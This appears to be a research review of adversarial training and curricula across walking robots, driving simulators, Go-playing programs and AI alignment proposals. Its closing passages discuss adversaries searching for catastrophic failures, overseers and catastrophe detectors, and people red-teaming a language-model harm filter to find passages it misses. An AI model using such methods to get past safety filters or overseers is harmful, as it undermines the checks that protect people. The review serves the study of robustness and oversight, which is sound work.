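Gilewicz and colleagues tested every policy on four sets of terrain. Three were random, at a quarter, half and full difficulty, and the fourth had stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that no method had trained on. Testing five robots on each set gave 20 comparisons. The *top group* in each comparison was the best method and all those not significantly worse. No method was in every top group. The terrain curriculum was in 13 of the 20 and ACCEL in 11. Uniform randomisation was in none, even on the full-difficulty random terrains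 it had trained on. Robust level replay was also in none, although it clearly beat uniform randomisation on two robots. PAIRED was in a top group only on Spot, where all 14 methods were within 3.8 percentage points of each other on the easiest random terrains.

The next table shows the best method for each robot on quarter-difficulty random terrain and on the unfamiliar set, with success rates.

| Robot | Best on random terrain | Best on unfamiliar terrain | Uniform randomisation (random / unfamiliar) |
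|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL variant, 91% | ACCEL variant, 59% | 85% / 53% |
| Go1 | ACCEL variant, 64% | Terrain curriculum, 46% | 35% / 30% |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum, 34% | ACCEL, 33% | 20% / 20% |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum, 60% | SFL, 45% | 21% / 22% |
| Spot | PAIRED variant, 18% | PAIRED variant, 23% | 15% / 10% |

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that did best on familiar terrain was not the best on unfamiliar terrain. Engineers who tested only on levels like those in training would have missed the best method for unfamiliar terrain.

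Much of the advantage on random terrain came from starting with easy levels. On Barkour, random levels at a tenth of full difficulty, with no selection, led to a success rate of 59.5 percent, about the same as the terrain curriculum's 60.1 percent. On unfamiliar terrain, the curriculum's success rate was 42.8 percent, against 28.3 percent for the easy random levels. Adjusting the difficulty therefore seems to help robots cope with new terrain. A good score on familiar terrain may only show that they learned to walk properly.

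The count of top groups is a rough measure because it depends on how much a method's results vary. On W01-TEK, one erratic PAIRED variant averaged 70 percent and was in a top group, while a consistent method that averaged 90 percent was not. The researchers also simplified SFL, and on two robots the success rates were still rising when training ended. More importantly for rare hazards, failures are common in this benchmark. At full difficulty, the best method succeeded on 19 percent of terrains with Go1 and on at most 5 percent with Go2, Barkour and Spot. The benchmark compares ways of teaching a robot to walk, and a method that is good at this may be poor at removing failures that happen once in 100,000 attempts.

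### When the agent loses the ability to learn

Replay scores come from the agent's own value network, so they are only as good as that network. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, November 2026) examines the network over billions of training steps in Kinetix, a collection of physics puzzles. With level replay, the network's parameters kept growing. In the most complex puzzles, the network also became worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones. The replay program kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved and was learning little from.

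They then kept the same replay rule and changed only how the agent learned. They capped the magnitude of the network's parameters and had it predict a range of possible returns, divided into categories, instead of a single number. This improved results with level replay, ACCEL and SFL without any extra experience. It also helped with plain random levels, so replay can't be the only cause of the deterioration. The experiments don't establish which changes in the network during training caused the deterioration, and they cover only one training algorithm and one set of puzzles.

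The same changes reduced forgetting. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained agents on small puzzles, then medium ones, then small ones again, keeping the store of past levels throughout. The ordinary agent lost much of its gains on medium puzzles, while the modified agent kept more.

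## What has adversarial scenario generation achieved for driving agents?

Engineers have trained agents on generated hazards more often in driving than in any other field. Recordings of real traffic supply realistic roads and vehicles but contain very few accidents, so most methods start from a recorded scene and make another vehicle drive dangerously.

### How closed-loop adversarial training works

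Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, introduced *closed-loop adversarial training*, in which the attacks change as the agent learns. They took 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and ran them in the simulator MetaDrive. The agent earns reward for progress towards its destination and pays a penalty for collisions. Each training episode has five steps:

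1. The program picks a recorded scene at random and leaves its first second unchanged.
2. A neural network that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths that one other vehicle might take over the next eight seconds, with a probability for each.
3. The program compares each path with the agent's last five drives through the same scene, and notes when the two vehicles would touch.
4. It gives the vehicle the path with the highest score.
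5. The agent drives through the altered scene, the learning algorithm updates its policy, and the program stores the new drive for later comparisons.

The score of path i is

$$\mathrm{score}_i = P_i\sum_j Q_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}}$$

where P_i is the path's predicted probability, Q_j is the probability of stored drive j under the agent's policy, and k_ij is the time step at which the vehicles first touch. A drive that the path doesn't touch adds nothing to the sum. The constant α is 0.99, so later collisions count for slightly less, because predictions become less certain with time.

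Suppose the five stored drives are equally probable. Path A has a predicted probability of 10 percent and would cause a collision in one of the five drives, while path B has a predicted probability of 4 percent and would cause a collision in four of them. Ignoring timing, A scores 0.10 × 1/5 = 0.02 and B scores 0.04 × 4/5 = 0.032, so the program picks B.

The first factor is meant to keep the attacks realistic, since a swerve that human drivers rarely make has a low predicted probability. But the program compares the 32 candidates only with each other, so if only one hits the agent, it selects that one, however unlikely it is.

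CAT uses the agent's stored drives to predict what it will do, but the agent may still react in time to avoid a crash. In tests on a trained agent, CAT's attacks led to a crash in 69 percent of 100 scenes, compared with 14 percent in the unaltered recordings. An earlier generator, STRIVE, reached 66 percent but took about two and a half minutes per scene, while CAT took about three seconds. Over thousands of training episodes, STRIVE would have added days to training.

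### Fewer crashes or more caution?

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100, first with the recorded traffic and then with attacks from CAT. *Route completion* is the share of the planned route that the agent covers.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
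| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Agents can reduce their crash rate by learning to stop or drive very slowly, so route completion matters too. Training against hand-written attacks cut crashes almost as much as CAT did, but the resulting agents covered about 10 percentage points less of the route. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the hand-written attacks had made these agents too cautious. CAT's agents crashed less than agents trained without attacks and got about as far in recorded traffic.

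The attack results are less informative than the results in recorded traffic because CAT generated the attacks for both training and testing, so the agent may have overfitted to them.

Even the best agents crashed in 13 percent of ordinary scenes. Some of these crashes may be artefacts, since replayed vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't brake for the agent. Still, as in the comparison of walking robots, failures are too common here for us to learn much about rare hazards from the results. CAT also makes only vehicles adversarial, so its agents never train against a dangerous pedestrian or cyclist.

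### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Like a maze adversary that walls in the goal, a program that looks only for collisions may create attacks that no driver could survive. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, addressed this by estimating which situations a driver could still escape. They define

$$V^{*}(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

where h is −1 when every other vehicle is farther away than a set distance, and positive when one is closer. The maximum finds the worst moment of a drive that starts in state s, and the minimum chooses the driving policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V* is zero or less, some policy could keep its distance throughout, and the state is *feasible*.

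A neural network learned V* from recorded drives by several driving programs. When the car's current and next states are both feasible, the attacker earns its usual reward for creating conflicts. Otherwise, its training favours moves that make the car's situation safer.

Chen and colleagues tested the attackers at junctions in CARLA, another driving simulator, against a fixed driving program. In one town, an attacker without the feasibility limit caused a collision in 37.5 percent of runs. The rate was 11.3 percent for an attacker that received a fixed penalty for infeasible states, and 5 percent for FREA. Near misses were still more common than in ordinary traffic, which suggests that the lower collision rate did not simply reflect a harmless attacker.

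The estimate of feasibility is imperfect. It changed with the learning algorithm's settings, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to limited data. The attackers also tended to break traffic rules, so an avoidable attack can still be unrealistic. Because the experiments used fixed drivers, they don't show that avoidable attacks make better training material.

*From Attacks to Curricula* did test this in training, using MetaDrive and 480 Waymo scenes. Its method checks whether a driver could survive an attack by running a rule-based expert that is given the future movements of every other vehicle. An attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85 percent of the route. The method then fine-tunes the path generator on pairs of solvable and unsolvable paths to make the solvable path in each pair more probable.

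This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, out of about 15,000 candidates. The minimum time to collision still averaged 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained about as close. Only 4 percent of the candidates were unsolvable to begin with, but the share may be higher among the attacks CAT would actually use, since it picks the candidates most likely to cause a collision.

The expert can misjudge whether an attack is solvable. It can brake for a car it could not yet have seen, so some "solvable" attacks may be unavoidable for a driver without knowledge of the future. A better driver might also have escaped attacks that the expert failed to avoid.

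The second part of the method chooses which scenes to replay. The program records how the current policy acts in 149 fixed test situations, and a neural network combines this *behavioural fingerprint* with details of a scene to predict whether the agent will succeed there. In the 10 percent of cases where the network was most confident of failure, the agent failed 88.5 percent of the time. The program then samples scenes in proportion to their predicted chance of failure. Unlike learnability, this rule gives the most weight to scenes where the agent never succeeds, so it relies on the generator to remove impossible ones.

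The table gives results on 98 test scenes.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion | Crash rate, attacks | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks, random scenes | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

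Making the attacks solvable seems to have helped a little, but in recorded traffic the difference from CAT is smaller than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenes by predicted failure made a larger difference there. Route completion rose as crashes fell, so the agents did not become safer by stopping. *From Attacks to Curricula* doesn't mention a second generator for its attack tests, so the tests don't show how the agents would handle unfamiliar attacks.

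CAT did worse here than in the original 2023 experiments, although the learning algorithm, simulator and source of scenes were the same. It reduced crashes by 14 percent in recorded traffic and 11 percent under attack, compared with 32 and 35 percent in 2023. Researchers who propose a new method have less reason to tune an old one, which may explain part of the gap.

### Attacks confined to critical moments

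An adversary can also disturb what the agent observes. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* does this in SUMO, a traffic simulator, where a car must turn left across oncoming traffic. The agent controls only its acceleration and receives 26 numbers, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. The adversary may interfere in at most 5 of an episode's 30 time steps. Each time, it chooses a target acceleration, and a search finds a small change to the 26 numbers that pushes the agent towards it.

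Because the training data contains too few attacks, the method stores attacked and undisturbed steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. It also penalises the agent for responding very differently to true and disturbed observations.

With the smallest disturbances, the resulting agent crashed in 3.7 percent of episodes, compared with 31.8 percent for the best alternative. The rates were 4.4 and 50.5 percent with medium disturbances, and 38.7 and 61.3 percent with the largest. The paper reports successful turns instead of route completion. Its agent completed 96 percent of turns with small and medium disturbances and 61 percent with the largest. The abstract claims a reduction in collisions of "at least 22.66%", which is the difference in percentage points for the largest disturbances.

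Part of this safety may come from slower driving. Without attacks, the agent and a standard agent both completed every turn, but the agent averaged 11.0 metres per second and the standard agent averaged 13.0.

A further test removed the limit on the number of attacks. The agent then had fewer collisions than one trained against constant attacks, but it completed slightly fewer turns. More episodes must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn, which suggests the agent was too cautious. Both kinds of attack came from versions of the same adversary, so this is a weak test of how well the agent would handle a different one.

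### Tests with unfamiliar attackers

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method that rewards the attacker for lowering the driver's total return instead of only for causing collisions. An agent that stalls at a junction also loses return, so the attacker can exploit excessive caution as well as recklessness.

In theory, the ideal attacker chooses path Y with probability

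$$P^{*}(Y)\propto P_{\mathrm{prior}}(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where P_prior is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, J is the driver's return if the attacker takes that path, and τ controls how strongly the attacker prefers damaging paths. With a very small τ, it always chooses the worst candidate, and the agent learned less well, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. With a large τ, the choice is nearly random.

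ADV-0 estimates J as CAT does, by comparing each candidate path with the agent's recent drives. It then updates the path generator to make the more damaging path in each pair more probable. ADV-0 can therefore learn to propose paths that were previously very unlikely, whereas CAT can only choose among the paths its fixed generator proposes. Consistent with this, ADV-0's attacks were less probable than CAT's under the original traffic model, though they scored similarly on a separate measure of physical realism.

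The experiments used MetaDrive and Waymo scenes, with six learning algorithms and five training runs for each. The table gives average crash rates, with route completion in brackets. No agent in the table had trained on attacks from SAGE, another generator.

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% (69.2%) | 18.3% (72.0%) | 15.9% (74.2%) |
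| CAT attacks | 36.8% (64.2%) | 31.3% (66.7%) | 27.1% (70.4%) |
| ADV-0 attacks | 37.4% (62.2%) | 33.2% (66.0%) | 28.9% (69.5%) |
| SAGE attacks | 33.9% (62.5%) | 30.7% (66.0%) | 26.3% (69.9%) |
| Hand-written attacks | 31.0% (63.8%) | 26.1% (67.6%) | 21.7% (71.0%) |

Training with CAT lowered the crash rate by 5.5 percentage points against CAT's own attacks and by 3.2 points against SAGE's, so more than half of the benefit also held against SAGE's attacks. Training with ADV-0 lowered it by 8.5 points against ADV-0's own attacks and by 7.6 points against SAGE's. CAT's gains were again much smaller than those reported in 2023, but this paper shares authors with *From Attacks to Curricula*, so the two results are not independent.

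A second test used dangerous or unusual situations from the Waymo recordings instead of generated ones, such as those in which two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of colliding. When the surrounding traffic could react, the ADV-0 agent had a near miss in 63 percent of these scenes, compared with 83 percent for the CAT agent and 90 percent for the agent trained on recorded traffic. These results are encouraging, although they measure near misses and not crashes.

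The paper also proves a lower bound on the agent's return in real traffic, but the bound is too loose to offer much assurance. It subtracts from the return under attack a penalty of

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

where V_max is the highest possible value of a state, γ is the discount factor and D measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from ordinary traffic. With a typical γ of 0.99 and a small D of 0.01, the penalty is 14 times V_max. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is doubtful for the strangest accidents.

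### Which scenes to start from

CAT and its successors used about 500 scenes, while the Waymo dataset has roughly 100,000. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) used up to 80,000 Waymo scenes in GPUDrive, which runs hundreds of scenes at once. Its program only chose which recorded scenes to replay, using prioritised level replay with several scores, and did not generate attacks.

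With 1,000 training scenes, the best versions needed a billion fewer steps than uniform sampling to reach a 99 percent success rate on unseen scenes, which cut training time by 77 percent. With 80,000 scenes, choosing scenes by learnability reduced the number of steps by 72 percent. A simple rule that favoured crowded scenes did equally well with 80,000 scenes, but not with fewer.

Success here means reaching the goal. An episode continues after a collision, so an agent can hit another car and still succeed, which means the 99 percent does not measure safety. Koprulu and colleagues also tried a stricter version of learnability that counts an arrival only if the agent did not collide or leave the road.

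The original level replay score, which treats good and bad surprises alike, gave high priority to scenes with crashes. With 1,000 scenes, it did only slightly better than uniform sampling, so replaying crashes more often is evidently not enough to speed up learning.

Realism is a problem here even without an attacker. The same policy controls every vehicle, so the agent practises among copies of itself and may never meet a driver who behaves very differently. Uniform sampling also produced more human-like driving than replay did, on measures of how vehicles use the road. Koprulu and colleagues point out that choosing different scenes can't correct this, because the reward doesn't include realism.

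Recorded scenes also limit what an attacker can do. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the recording car never moves in 20 percent of Waymo recordings, and that 30 percent start with no other road user within 10 metres. Changing another vehicle's path may achieve little in such scenes.

Their method, AdvScene, leaves the driving alone and changes where one vehicle starts and where it wants to go. A neural network first learns to generate realistic scenes and to insert an extra vehicle into them. Reinforcement learning then trains only the part that inserts the vehicle. For each generated scene, the simulator PufferDrive lets fixed driving policies control all the vehicles, and the program assigns a reward:

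| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid scene, such as a vehicle off the road or a collision within the first second | −1 |
| Collision that counts as the tested car's fault | 1 |
| Tested car comes within 3 seconds of a collision | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Collision that isn't the tested car's fault | 0 |
| Vehicles only pass near each other | up to 0.3 |

The intermediate rewards guide the generator towards crashes, which good drivers rarely have. Across 12 combinations of driving policies, AdvScene substantially increased both close approaches and collisions that were the tested car's fault.

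This partly answers the objection that attackers behave unrealistically, because the inserted vehicle uses the same driving policy as the rest of the traffic and isn't trying to hit anyone. The reward also discourages crashes that the tested car did not cause, but its test of fault is crude. The tested car is counted at fault if its front hits something while it is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, even if the other vehicle had just cut in. Wu and colleagues kept the tested drivers fixed, so the value of these scenes for training is still unknown.

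### Photorealistic scenes

MetaDrive and GPUDrive don't reproduce what a car's cameras record. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) therefore builds dangerous scenes from 3D reconstructions of real streets. Its program chooses a point on the car's recorded route and plans a path that brings another vehicle there at the same moment. It then plans how the car can escape by swerving or braking, and generates the camera images. It rejects head-on attacks by moving vehicles if it can't find a way to steer around them, so each training example comes with a solution.

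This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the driving program copies the planned escape instead of finding one by trial and error. Theocharous and colleagues fine-tuned two existing driving programs, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 generated scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary recordings. They then tested both programs on NeuroNCAP, a separately developed benchmark that places cars on a collision course in photorealistic scenes.

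SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent, while UniAD improved only modestly. UniAD had learned to plan paths much closer to the recommended escapes, but this helped little once its own decisions affected what happened next. The researchers gave SparseDrive, which chooses among 18 template paths, nine more based on the generated escapes, whereas for UniAD they retrained only the parts that predict movement and plan the route.

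The benchmark is a stronger test than attacks from the training generator, although both use scenes from the same dataset, nuScenes. The gain may still be somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported the version of SparseDrive from the second round of fine-tuning, which did best, and later rounds made it worse. Collision rates on the benchmark also can't show whether the program now brakes or swerves when there is no danger. Theocharous and colleagues checked ordinary driving separately, but only by comparing planned paths with recorded ones, the kind of test that had overstated UniAD's improvement.

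## Does training against one adversary protect against the next?

In most of the driving tests, the attackers were not trained against the finished agent. A harder test is to freeze the trained agent and then train a new adversary to beat it. If the new adversary succeeds easily, adversarial training has taught the agent to handle little beyond the hazards that the original adversary found.

The answer matters for two proposals from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Both depend on finding catastrophic situations before the system goes into use.

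### Learning from catastrophes in advance

*Online Learning 2* describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's in which an AI system has to choose one of several candidate policies for real use. It can first try them in an exploration phase, where the catastrophes it observes do no harm because they happen in simulation or because human overseers only evaluate the choices. This is a *bandit* problem, in which a learner finds out how good each option is by trying it.

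On input x, policy i earns a reward R_i(x) between 0 and 1 and runs a risk C_i(x) of catastrophe. Its payoff is

$$R_i(x)-\frac{C_i(x)}{\tau}$$

where τ is the tolerated risk. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million points. The number of trials that guarantees a good choice grows with the square of the range of payoffs, so testing on ordinary inputs could take an enormous number of them.

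The learner therefore draws inputs from a guess q̂_i(x) about where policy i fails, and corrects for this with importance weights. Let q_i(x) be the true distribution of the inputs on which that policy causes catastrophes. The guess must contain a *grain of truth*:

$$\hat q_i(x)\ge\frac{q_i(x)}{a}$$

for some known constant a. With a = 100, the guess can be quite wrong, but it must produce each dangerous input at least a hundredth as often as that input occurs among the policy's real catastrophes. The weighted risk on any input is then at most a times the policy's overall risk. If the overall risk is within the tolerance, no penalty exceeds a, so the learner can cap penalties at a without changing that policy's average. A policy above the tolerance still has an average penalty of at least 1 after capping, which cancels any reward it could earn. The number of trials now grows with a² instead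 of 1/τ², which in this example makes it about 100 million times smaller.

The grain-of-truth condition is a stricter form of the support condition for importance sampling. If the guess leaves out one way of failing, no value of a satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. *Online Learning 2* says that a good enough guess for every policy and every input may be very difficult to find. The method also assumes that the learner knows the distribution of inputs in real use, that at least one policy never causes a catastrophe, and that the system can't escape from the simulation.

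Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a broader case for adversarial training in 2018. In this method, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model fail catastrophically, and the model then trains on them. An overseer has to recognise the failures, and Christiano thought the method was much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly assumes a "catastrophe detector" with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe.

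Christiano also described the main weakness. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, the adversary finds the sixteenth within a day but only the twenty-fourth within a year, and the real world is complex enough to produce many others. One remedy he suggested is to let the adversary change some of the model's internal computations directly, so that it doesn't have to find an input that would cause those changes. Designers would have to limit this power, because an adversary with too much of it could make any model fail. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops the proposal using a standard of acceptable behaviour, chosen so that designers could be content with any model that always meets it and earns a high average reward.

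Christiano worried mainly about models that competently pursue a goal nobody intended, and did not think it necessary to eliminate every failure caused by confusion. Experiments that use regret to expose unintended goals are closer to his concern than the examples below of robots and Go programs, which fail because they are confused. But an adversary has to find a failure of either kind before training can remove it.

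### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contact games between simulated robots trained by *self-play* (here, practising against earlier versions of their opponents). They fixed the policy of one robot, the *victim*, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's own training. The opponent could influence the victim only by moving its own body.

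In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The original blocker won 47 percent of games, while the new one won 86 percent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99 percent of games against the new blocker, although it did much worse against the original one, so seeing the new blocker had caused the falls. The new blocker had learned to take particular positions that the runner's network handled badly. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1 percent of games.

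The attack did not always work. In a sumo game where a player loses by falling, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One of the three victims fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the other two lost less often than they did to ordinary opponents. The attack did much worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these robots are harder to confuse because 15 numbers describe the opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid.

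The researchers then trained the runner against the new blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent. A runner trained only against this blocker lost its ability to play against the original one. A runner trained against both retained more of it, but the original blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 percent. When the researchers repeated the attack on each retrained runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had.

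However, the second generation of adversaries won through physical contact, by lying down and tripping the runner. Training had apparently removed the runner's tendency to collapse at the sight of a strange pose. Gleave and colleagues took this progress as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale, with many adversaries.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

Those robots were not especially good at their games, so they could have failed because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

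The adversary is a similar program, but it trains on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches for a move, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It starts from a random network and first plays early, weak versions of KataGo, moving to a stronger one whenever it wins often enough.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. With 0.13 percent as much training as KataGo, it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

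Repeating the attack on the protected version of KataGo produced a different strategy. The new adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97 percent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a move can take over an hour. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

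The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professional Go players, but loses to human amateurs. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent could exploit KataGo in this way.

People can also learn the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without a computer's help to win over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Ordinary good play is far less effective. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo in game two of a match in July 2026. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reported that this was the first official win by a professional against the program. Shin won the match 2–1, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

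*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) also reports a gap between strength and robustness, in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against opponents trained specifically to beat them. Each agent was trained only once.

### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the hardened program, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

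Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, they trained a new program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

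The table gives the results and each adversary's total training time, in days on one V100 graphics processor. The total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program under attack | Cost of adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo without defence, June 2022 | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | 3,378 | 4,096 | 47% |
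| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,476 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 3,671 | 4,096 | 75% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, final adversary | 7,337 | 4,096 | 59% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race, separately trained adversary | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 2,632 | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries capture rings, although the rings differ in size and in the stones inside them. Another adversary found a new weakness in the December 2023 program. It gets KataGo to give away two stones, then uses a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

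Repeated adversarial training did protect KataGo against attacks it had already faced. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. The final version even held off the separately trained adversary at 4,096 visits. But the training also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the final version lost 66 percent of games to the version it had started from.

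Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard called *human robustness*, which a program meets if it never makes a game-losing mistake that an ordinarily skilled human would have avoided. None of the defended programs came close to meeting it, because they lost to attacks that an amateur can see how to stop almost every time. To save most rings, a player only needs to capture the weak group inside before the ring itself is captured.

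The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't apply to the program that Shin played.

### Why KataGo did not learn the general lesson

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post summarising these results, KataGo's developer attributes the failure to the number of possible ring positions. Rings vary in size, the space they enclose, whether the group inside can survive, and whether they are racing against a group outside. These features combine into a vast number of cases. Self-play covers ordinary fights well but seldom produces rings, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer to them. An adversary needs only one case that works, and once it has found one, its training does little to push it towards others. Each round of training therefore covers only one small part of the problem for KataGo.

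Here the grain-of-truth assumption failed in practice. The hand-made positions were a guess about where KataGo loses, and they left out most of the ways it could lose.

A different network may help, but a test against an old adversary can't establish this. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut an adversary program's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. The pure transformer of Tseng and colleagues at first lost only 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 percent, even though the transformer was searching 128 times as much.

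Training against more varied attacks would address the cause more directly. Populations of adversaries reduced overfitting in control tasks. *Keep on Going* (2025) warns that a robot can overfit to a weak adversary, since a zero-sum game doesn't guarantee that the adversary keeps improving. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for many different situations in which an agent does badly, without having to train an opponent. Such a search could find more kinds of failure with the same computation, but nobody has yet shown that this would be enough to protect Go agents.

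Adversarial training can generalise better when the adversary has fewer options. Ma and colleagues' best lane-keeping agent withstood a new adversary that could only disturb its steering and acceleration. Some driving agents also coped better with an unfamiliar attack generator, though that generator did not adapt to them. A Go opponent, by contrast, repeatedly chooses from hundreds of moves and can plan a ring of stones a hundred moves ahead. Adversarial training therefore protects against more than the exact attacks used in training, but how much more depends on how many different attacks are possible.

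### Does each round raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders may not need perfect robustness. If every round of training makes the next attack harder, attacks eventually become impractical. Wang and colleagues considered this plausible for KataGo because their adversary needed more computation for each percentage point it gained against the hardened program than against the original.

The best evidence that training against one adversary gives some protection against the next comes from the arms race between the Go program KataGo and its adversaries. An adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days won 97 percent of games against the undefended KataGo when it searched 4,096 visits per move, whereas one trained for 7,337 GPU-days won only 59 percent against the final defended version. Adversaries trained separately against that version stopped improving at high visits. When KataGo searched little, though,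 the defence barely slowed the attack. After 500 GPU-days, one new adversary was winning over 60 percent of games at 256 visits, which was less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended program.

The compute needed to attack KataGo did not rise steadily as KataGo trained against earlier attacks. Each new adversary started from an earlier one, so these figures count only the additional training. The attack on the May 2023 program took 1,155 GPU-days. The next two attacks both started from that adversary. The one on the December 2023 program took 1,098 GPU-days, while the one on the May 2024 program took only 293 and won more often, although KataGo had by then trained on positions from the previous attacks. A different training schedule may explain part of the reduction. In the five months between the December and May programs, KataGo's own training used about 8,000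 GPU-days, nearly all of it on ordinary games.

In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that the main thing missing is a faster way to find attacks. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still probing it, since all of these attacks relied on the program staying the same.

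Similar evidence exists for language models. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People searched for harmful passages that the filter would miss, some of them using a software tool, and the researchers then trained the filter on what they found. Afterwards, these people took about twice as long to find another failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. The filter worked as well as before on ordinary text. This is a real improvement, but someone who can spend an hour will still usually find a failure. Stopping a determined attacker would take several more doublings, and the later ones may be harder than the first.

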